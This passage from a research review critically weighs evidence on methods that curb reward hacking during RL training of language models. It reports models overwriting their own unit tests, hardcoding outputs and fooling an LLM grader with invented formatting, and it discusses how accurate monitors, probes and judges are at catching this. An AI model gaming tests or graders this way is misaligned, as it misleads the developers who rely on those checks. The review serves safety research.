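The appendices give enough detail to check most of the rival explanations. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, trying $10^{-6}$, $3\times10^{-6}$ and $5\times10^{-6}$. Gradient regularization did best at the highest rate and the baselines at the middle one, so a wider grid could only have increased gradient regularization's lead on the measure used for tuning. However, the team reused these rates for the other two model sizes, where the baselines may have needed different ones.

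Slower learning can't explain the result. Runs with gradient regularization took larger steps than runs with the other methods, and they reached their stopping points after 22.1, 8.5 and 17.3 minutes in the three pipelines, compared with 29.9, 41.1 and 19.8 minutes for runs with a KL penalty.

The search over penalty strengths was less even. For the two smaller models, the paper lists five KL coefficients and three strengths for gradient regularization. For the largest, it lists two KL coefficients, 0.05 and 0.1, and one strength for gradient regularization. Gradient regularization therefore had the smaller search at that size, so extra trials don't explain its lead. But the better of two KL coefficients is always at the edge of the grid, so a stronger or weaker penalty might have closed some of the 6.4-point gap. The paper also seems to leave out some trials, because the best gradient regularization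 strength for the 1.5-billion-parameter model was 0.03, which isn't in the listed grid of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

Every method in the AlpacaFarm comparison used early stopping, which avoids a serious problem in the reward-shaping study, where the baselines ran too long. But it also means the results compare the methods at their peaks and don't show how quickly each one declines afterward.

GPT-4.1 nano labeled the reward model's training data and also scored the final answers, so some of the gain could reflect its biases. Rescoring the answers with a judge from another model family would take very little compute.

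On Reddit summaries, the evidence for gradient regularization itself is weaker, because the team mainly tested resets of the reference model, which they interpret as an indirect form of it. Judged by a gold model, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model had a win rate of 62.2% with a tuned KL penalty and 78.1% with resets, but for Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters the two methods tied, at 82.0% and 82.5%. The appendix also tests explicit gradient regularization on the same Pythia model at four strengths. The best scored 58.4%, which is below the KL penalty if both figures are win rates from runs of similar length. These were single-seed ablations, so they don't show that the KL penalty is better, but the paper has no result on this task in which explicit gradient regularization beats it.

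The team used 200 training steps between resets and found that 400 took too much compute. The extra steps that resets require don't seem to explain the whole gain on Pythia. In one comparison, runs with and without resets had similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold score. The team also tried gradually weakening an ordinary KL penalty so that its theoretical optimum matched that of the resets. This helped, but less than the resets did.

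### A language model as the reward

The largest gains came when another language model supplied the reward. The team trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and had a 1.5-billion-parameter model grade each solution. They measured true accuracy separately, using a rule-based check of the final answer instead of the grader used in training. Without any restraint, the models learned to fool the grader by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

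| Method | Accuracy, 0.5 billion parameters | Accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No restraint | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | **41.0%** | **67.8%** |

The smaller model's results are averages over three seeds with standard deviations of 1.7 to 3.8 points, so seed noise can't explain gradient regularization's 17-point lead over the KL penalty. Tuning might explain some of it. The team reused the penalty strengths from the earlier experiments without tuning them. They also tried two learning rates for gradient regularization and for unrestrained training, but list only one for the KL penalty. The unrestrained model's accuracy peaked early, so a checkpoint from near the peak would have beaten the run's final score, and with the larger model even the untrained checkpoint would have beaten it.

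Gradient regularization compares more favorably on compute. With the 1.5-billion-parameter grader, it reached about the same accuracy as unrestrained training with a 4-billion-parameter grader, and took 84 minutes instead of 88. A developer could therefore use it in place of a better grader without adding training time. Ackermann and colleagues warn, though, that it might fail if the reward has a broad, flat region of wrong answers, because it wouldn't steer training away from that region.

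None of these papers describes a placebo run. For gradient regularization, a placebo could compute the second gradient after a step of the same length in a random direction. The table below compares the studies' other controls. "Not done" means the paper shows that the team skipped the step, and "not reported" means the paper doesn't show whether they did it.

| Experiment | Tuning of the baseline's KL penalty | Learning-rate sweep | Models compared | Training seeds | Main rival explanations left |
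|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembles under PPO (Coste and colleagues) | By final gold score, for each method | Not reported | Final, after 3,000 steps | Three, all with one ensemble | Total size of the reward models; choice of the five models |
| PAR, main comparison (*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*) | Not done; coefficient of 0.005 | Not reported | Final, after one pass | Not reported | Stronger effective KL penalty; stopping time |
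| BSPO, synthetic experiments (*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*) | Not reported for the main curves; several values in a separate plot | Not reported | Training curves and final models | Not reported | Weak tuning of baselines; luck |
| Gradient regularization, AlpacaFarm (Ackermann and colleagues) | Five values for the two smaller models, two for the largest | Three rates per method at 1.5 billion parameters; not done at other sizes | Early-stopped by training win rate | Three full pipelines at 1.5 billion parameters, one at other sizes | Narrow KL search at 3 billion parameters; shared judge |
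| Gradient regularization, language-model grader (Ackermann and colleagues) | Not done | Two rates without restraint; not reported for the KL penalty | Final | Three at 0.5 billion parameters, one at 1.5 billion | Untuned KL penalty; stopping time |

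## The evidence on tasks with exploitable graders

Researchers can count hacks more easily on tasks with exploitable graders than with learned reward models, because they can run the original tests on every answer. But the same rival explanations apply.

### A benchmark with overwritable tests

In December 2025, Wong and colleagues published *Steering RL Training*, which compares mitigations in the coding environment where Qwen3-4B can overwrite its own tests. They trained the model on 992 medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. A program that passed the tests earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned 0.5. The prompt included the name of the function that would run the tests, but not the fact that the model could replace it. An answer counted as a hack if it passed the model's own version of the tests but failed the real ones.

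Every run used GRPO for 200 steps at a learning rate of $7\times10^{-5}$, with three seeds per method. Without a mitigation, the model found the exploit within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. After training, it hacked in 79% of its test answers, and in another 14% it solved the problem but also overwrote the tests. Models trained without the loophole hacked in about 0% of their answers.

Two of the mitigations need a monitor that flags suspected hacks. The penalty subtracts 3 points from each flagged answer, and screening leaves flagged answers out of the update. The team tried both with five monitors: a perfect one based on the real tests, two copies of it with random errors (90% and 70% accurate), a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations), and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge.

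With the perfect monitor, hacking fell to about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, yet the model hacked in none of the three penalty runs that used it and in one of the three screening runs. The judge was right only about half the time. Using it for the penalty still gave some protection, but the model hacked in two of the three screening runs and learned much less with either method.

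Overall, 4 of 15 screening runs ended with more than 20% hacking, compared with 1 of 15 penalty runs. Fisher's test gives $p = 0.33$, so the penalty's advantage could easily be luck. Screening did less damage to learning, as its models solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than penalty models at the same monitor accuracy (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). That analysis counts each run as one observation, so it allows for differences between seeds.

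The team also tested inoculation prompting, which needs no monitor. During training, an instruction at the start of the prompt invites or permits the model to hack. The model is meant to learn to hack only when asked, and so to stop once developers remove the instruction. This had worked in earlier experiments with supervised fine-tuning. Here it gave modest protection, and runs varied widely, from little hacking to almost complete learning of the exploit. The instruction that described the loophole outright gave the most protection but also reduced coding performance the most.

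In one inoculation run, the model never learned to hack during training, so that run can't show that removing the instruction helped. A placebo run with an irrelevant instruction would show how much of the protection comes simply from changing the prompt.

### What three seeds and 200 steps can show

The benchmark's main significance test is a paired t-test across 113 test problems. For each problem, the team averaged 30 scores (ten answers from each of three seeds) and compared the average with that of the models trained without the loophole. The test therefore shows whether a difference between these particular models would hold on new problems, but not whether new training runs would reproduce it.

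For example, the penalty with the 90%-accurate monitor had an average hack rate of 15%, with one hacked run out of three. Suppose the three rates were 45%, 0% and 0%, and the hacked run's rate varied between problems with a standard deviation of 30 points. Calculated across problems, the standard error of the average would be about 0.9 points, so the 15% would look very precise. Calculated across the three runs, the 95% interval would extend about 65 points either way. The same doubt applies to the surprising result that models trained with the perfect monitor solved more problems than models trained without the loophole ($p < 0.01$).

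None of the penalty runs with the less accurate 70% monitor ended with a hacking rate above 20%. A team that ran only one seed per monitor could therefore have concluded that the less accurate monitor works better.

The results also depend on the size of the penalty. Suppose a monitor has accuracy $a$ on hacks and honest answers alike, and the penalty is 3 points. A hack earns $3.5 - 3a$ on average. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability $s$ earns $0.5 + 3s - 3(1-a)$, because the monitor sometimes flags it by mistake. Honest work pays better when

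$$s > 2(1-a)$$

With a 90%-accurate monitor, honest attempts earn more reward on average than hacking only if the model solves more than 20% of problems. The starting model solved about 20% of the training problems, which is close to break-even, so small differences between seeds could have decided the outcome. With a penalty of 4 points, honest attempts would earn more than hacking even if they never succeeded, but mistaken flags would do more damage. With the 70% monitor, break-even is at 60%, which would suggest more hacking than the three runs showed. Either average reward is only part of the explanation or three runs were too few.

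The 200-step limit can also hide hacking that a method only delays. If the exploit normally appears after 80 steps, a method that delays it 2.5-fold will show no hacking when the run ends. Hacking already rose slowly in some runs screened with the perfect monitor.

### How reliably the environment produces hacking

One user ran the released code without a mitigation and saw almost no hacking, for unknown reasons. In a comment on *Mitigating reward hacking through RL training interventions*, the project's page on the research funding site Manifund, another user, Michael Clark, wrote that the code "replicates."

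The wording of the prompt also seems to matter. When the team added that the test function raises an error if any test fails, the hacking rate was only about 21%. This was a single run, but the reduction is large enough to justify including clearer instructions among the baselines. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a different set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack on these problems unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks, so the 79% rate is specific to the team's environment.

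### Ten seeds and longer runs

In November 2026, Wong, Engels and Nanda published a much larger follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained each method with ten seeds for 400 steps in the coding environment, and their main measure was the share of hacked runs. A run counts as hacked if hacks outnumber correct answers during training or if the model's accuracy falls below half the starting model's. The second condition prevents a mitigation from looking safe by ruining the model.

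Under the new design, four of ten runs with screening hacked, even with a perfect monitor. None of the three earlier runs hacked, but that may have been luck, since three runs would all finish without hacking 22% of the time if the true rate were 40%. The earlier runs may also have been too short. Screening removes only answers that overwrite the tests and fail the real ones. A correct answer that also overwrites the tests still earns its reward, so overwriting can become more common during training.

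Penalties based on a probe or a judge also did worse than before, and the model hacked in most of these runs. The comparison with the earlier study isn't exact, because the monitors differed. The original probe was trained on examples of this exploit, while the follow-up's standard probe was trained on unrelated examples of deception. A probe the team trained on hacks from the coding environment was again highly effective at suppressing them.

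The follow-up also includes something close to a placebo, a simulated monitor that was right 50% of the time, so its flags carried no information about hacking. Among the simulated monitors, higher accuracy was associated with less hacking, which suggests that penalties work because of what the monitor detects and not just because they disturb training. The comparison is imperfect because a 50% monitor flags half of all answers, while an accurate one flags very few when hacking is rare.

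Training on easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. On the standard dataset, where the starting model solved 20% of problems, all ten unmonitored runs hacked. On an easier dataset, where it solved 49%, six of ten did. Fisher's test gives $p = 0.087$ for that comparison alone, but monitored runs showed the same pattern. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easier problems. To check whether the easier problems only delayed hacking, the team extended all the easy-dataset runs to 800 steps and found almost the same hack rates and accuracy as at 400.

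The extension is weaker evidence if the extra steps used a low learning rate. The original runs gradually lowered the rate, and steps taken at its lowest values would barely change the model. The team left the other runs at 400 steps to save money, so a long delay could still explain some of the monitored results. They chose the hyperparameters in a sweep for performance and used the same ones for every method, which keeps the comparison simple but doesn't show whether a lower learning rate would prevent hacking.

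### Advantage Modification

*From Rebound to Remedy* (April 2026) studies a similar loophole in two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. It proposes Advantage Modification, which uses a direction in the model's activations to score how strongly each answer resembles taking a shortcut. The direction comes from 60 pairs of sentences about non-coding situations, such as closing a support ticket with or without fixing the problem.

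Let $z$ be the number of standard deviations by which an answer's shortcut score exceeds the average for its prompt. For answers with $z > 0$, the stronger version of the method replaces the reward $r$ with

$$r' = r\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Since $\sigma(z)$ is above one half when $z$ is positive, $\alpha = 2$ turns every positive reward with an above-average shortcut score negative. A successful hack with $z = 1$ drops from 3.5 to −1.6. At $\alpha = 1$ it would keep 0.9, more than the 0.5 for a wrong program that compiles. This fits the measured results for Phi-4-mini, whose hack rate fell from 84.0% at $\alpha = 1$ to 24.9% at $\alpha = 2$.

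All the methods in the main comparison trained for 200 steps with the same optimizer settings:

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: correct | Llama-3.2-3B: hacks | Llama-3.2-3B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With exploit, no mitigation | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction removed while generating answers | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
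| Advantage Modification | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Without exploit, no mitigation | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The paper chose $\alpha = 2$ using Phi-4-mini's measured hack rates, and it reports the 24.9% from that search as its main result. Selection alone can't explain the reduction, because the same value also reduced hacking on Llama and on two Qwen3 models, where the rate fell from 79.0% to 18.1% and from 75.2% to 16.0%.

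The lead over the judge penalty is much less certain. It is 6.7 points for Phi-4-mini and 8.5 for Llama, and the paper reports neither error bars nor the number of seeds. The search over strengths covered Advantage Modification but not the judge penalty. The paper says the judge does worse because it intervenes only at inference time, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the judge penalty as a training-time intervention.

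Slower learning could also explain the reduction in hacking, because the formula also removes the reward from honest answers whose shortcut scores are above average. This barely affected accuracy when the models trained without the exploit (15.0% against 15.2% for Phi-4-mini). But the results don't include the starting models' accuracy, so it's unclear how much any of the models learned. A placebo test would be easy to run, because the paper already has directions for verbosity, formality and code style that barely distinguish hacks from other answers. Using one of them in the formula would show how much of the benefit comes from detecting shortcuts.

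### Adversarial Reward Auditing

The broadest set of baselines is in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (February 2026). Its method, ARA, trains a detector called the Auditor against a model that searches for exploits. It then multiplies each reward by $A^\gamma$, where $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine and $\gamma$ sets the strength. In the coding task, a model can write a general solution, hardcode the expected outputs or tamper with the tests. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4 deciding which answers game the tests:

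| Method | Gaming | Correct on held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| ODIN | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| Adv-RM (reward model retrained on adversarial examples) | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| InfoRM | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| RM-FT (reward model retrained on ARA's exploits) | 32.3% | 36.8% |
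| ARA | **18.4%** | **38.4%** |

ARA reduces gaming most and solves the most problems, so it isn't just learning less than PPO. The KL penalty helps much less than ARA, just as it helped much less than gradient regularization against a language-model grader. RM-FT is an especially useful control because it has access to the same discovered exploits. Its 13.9-point gap to ARA suggests that the Auditor contributes something beyond the extra data.

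An ablation in the paper works almost like a placebo. When the Auditor learned from randomly chosen examples of exploits, it was barely better than chance at detecting them, but gaming still fell from 56.9% to 39.6%, which is 45% of the full method's reduction. The corresponding shares are 59% for sycophancy and 56% for answer length. The weak Auditor still had a little information, so this is not entirely a placebo effect. But shrinking the rewards also makes any KL penalty relatively stronger, which could reduce hacking whether or not the Auditor detects anything.

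The baselines also don't include PPO with early stopping. The paper describes PPO's true performance on code as collapsing below the starting model's, but the table shows PPO 5.5 points above the starting model. The two results probably come from different measures or checkpoints. If an early PPO checkpoint had most of the accuracy gain and little gaming, ARA's advantage would be much smaller.

ARA did better on all three tasks with all three models, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But unequal tuning could still explain the consistent results, since a better hyperparameter search would help in every case. The best $\gamma$, judged by the same kinds of measures as the final results, was 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for code.

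### Closing the loopholes instead

Developers can also change the environment to make hacks harder to carry out. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested this on 13 finished models from four companies, in tasks such as searching logs and building data pipelines. The hardened version restricted access to files, protected the grading code, checked intermediate steps and randomized some outputs. Exploits fell from 6.5% of observations to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

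This experiment involved no training, so learning rate, stopping time and training seeds can't explain the difference. The remaining doubts are about measurement. The 95% interval for the reduction, 4.8 to 6.6 points, treats every separately scored step or chain of steps as independent, although they all come from the same 13 models. The models' individually reported rates average about 4.6%, so the 6.5% baseline probably reflects a different mix of runs.

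The detector could also miss new kinds of exploit. Thaman checked 50 unflagged runs by hand and found no missed exploits, but that result is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 5.8%, about as large as the reported reduction. The benefit also depends on the baseline. In one task, the original environment kept a file with the answers next to the input data. Thaman argues that public test environments are often similarly open, but developers who already keep answers out of reach would benefit less.

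Hardening the environment removes opportunities to hack, so the result doesn't show that the models became less inclined to hack. It also doesn't show what a model would learn from training in the hardened environment.

### Where the studies agree

The best-supported conclusion is that models hack more when honest success is harder. *From Rebound to Remedy* tested this directly by limiting how many correct answers could contribute to each update. In both models, successful hacking took over sooner when the limit was lower. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking after its first failed attempts, though Llama did. Thaman made tasks harder without changing the available exploits, and hacking rose in all 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 0% to 1.8%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero (from 13.9% to 22.3%). Together with the results on easier problems, this evidence covers many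 models, both during and after training.

The studies also agree that reducing the reward for detected hacks can greatly reduce hacking, if the detector is good enough and the reduction is large enough. Their results are less independent than they look, because the two LeetCode studies by Wong and colleagues and the Advantage Modification study all used a learning rate of $7\times10^{-5}$ and 256 answers per step. If a lower learning rate would have prevented most of the hacking, as it did in Li and colleagues' toy task, none of the three studies would have shown it.

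Closing a known loophole worked at least as well as any training method. Models trained without the exploit rarely hacked even when they later could, and *From Rebound to Remedy* acknowledges that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than its own method. Training-time mitigations are therefore most useful against loopholes that developers haven't found, where the evidence is much weaker. In the follow-up, a probe trained on general deception usually failed to prevent hacking. In a cross-domain test of ARA, an Auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code gaming reduced it to 19.6%. Advantage Modification did better with a direction learned outside coding, but its developers chose its strength by measuring hacks in the same coding environment.
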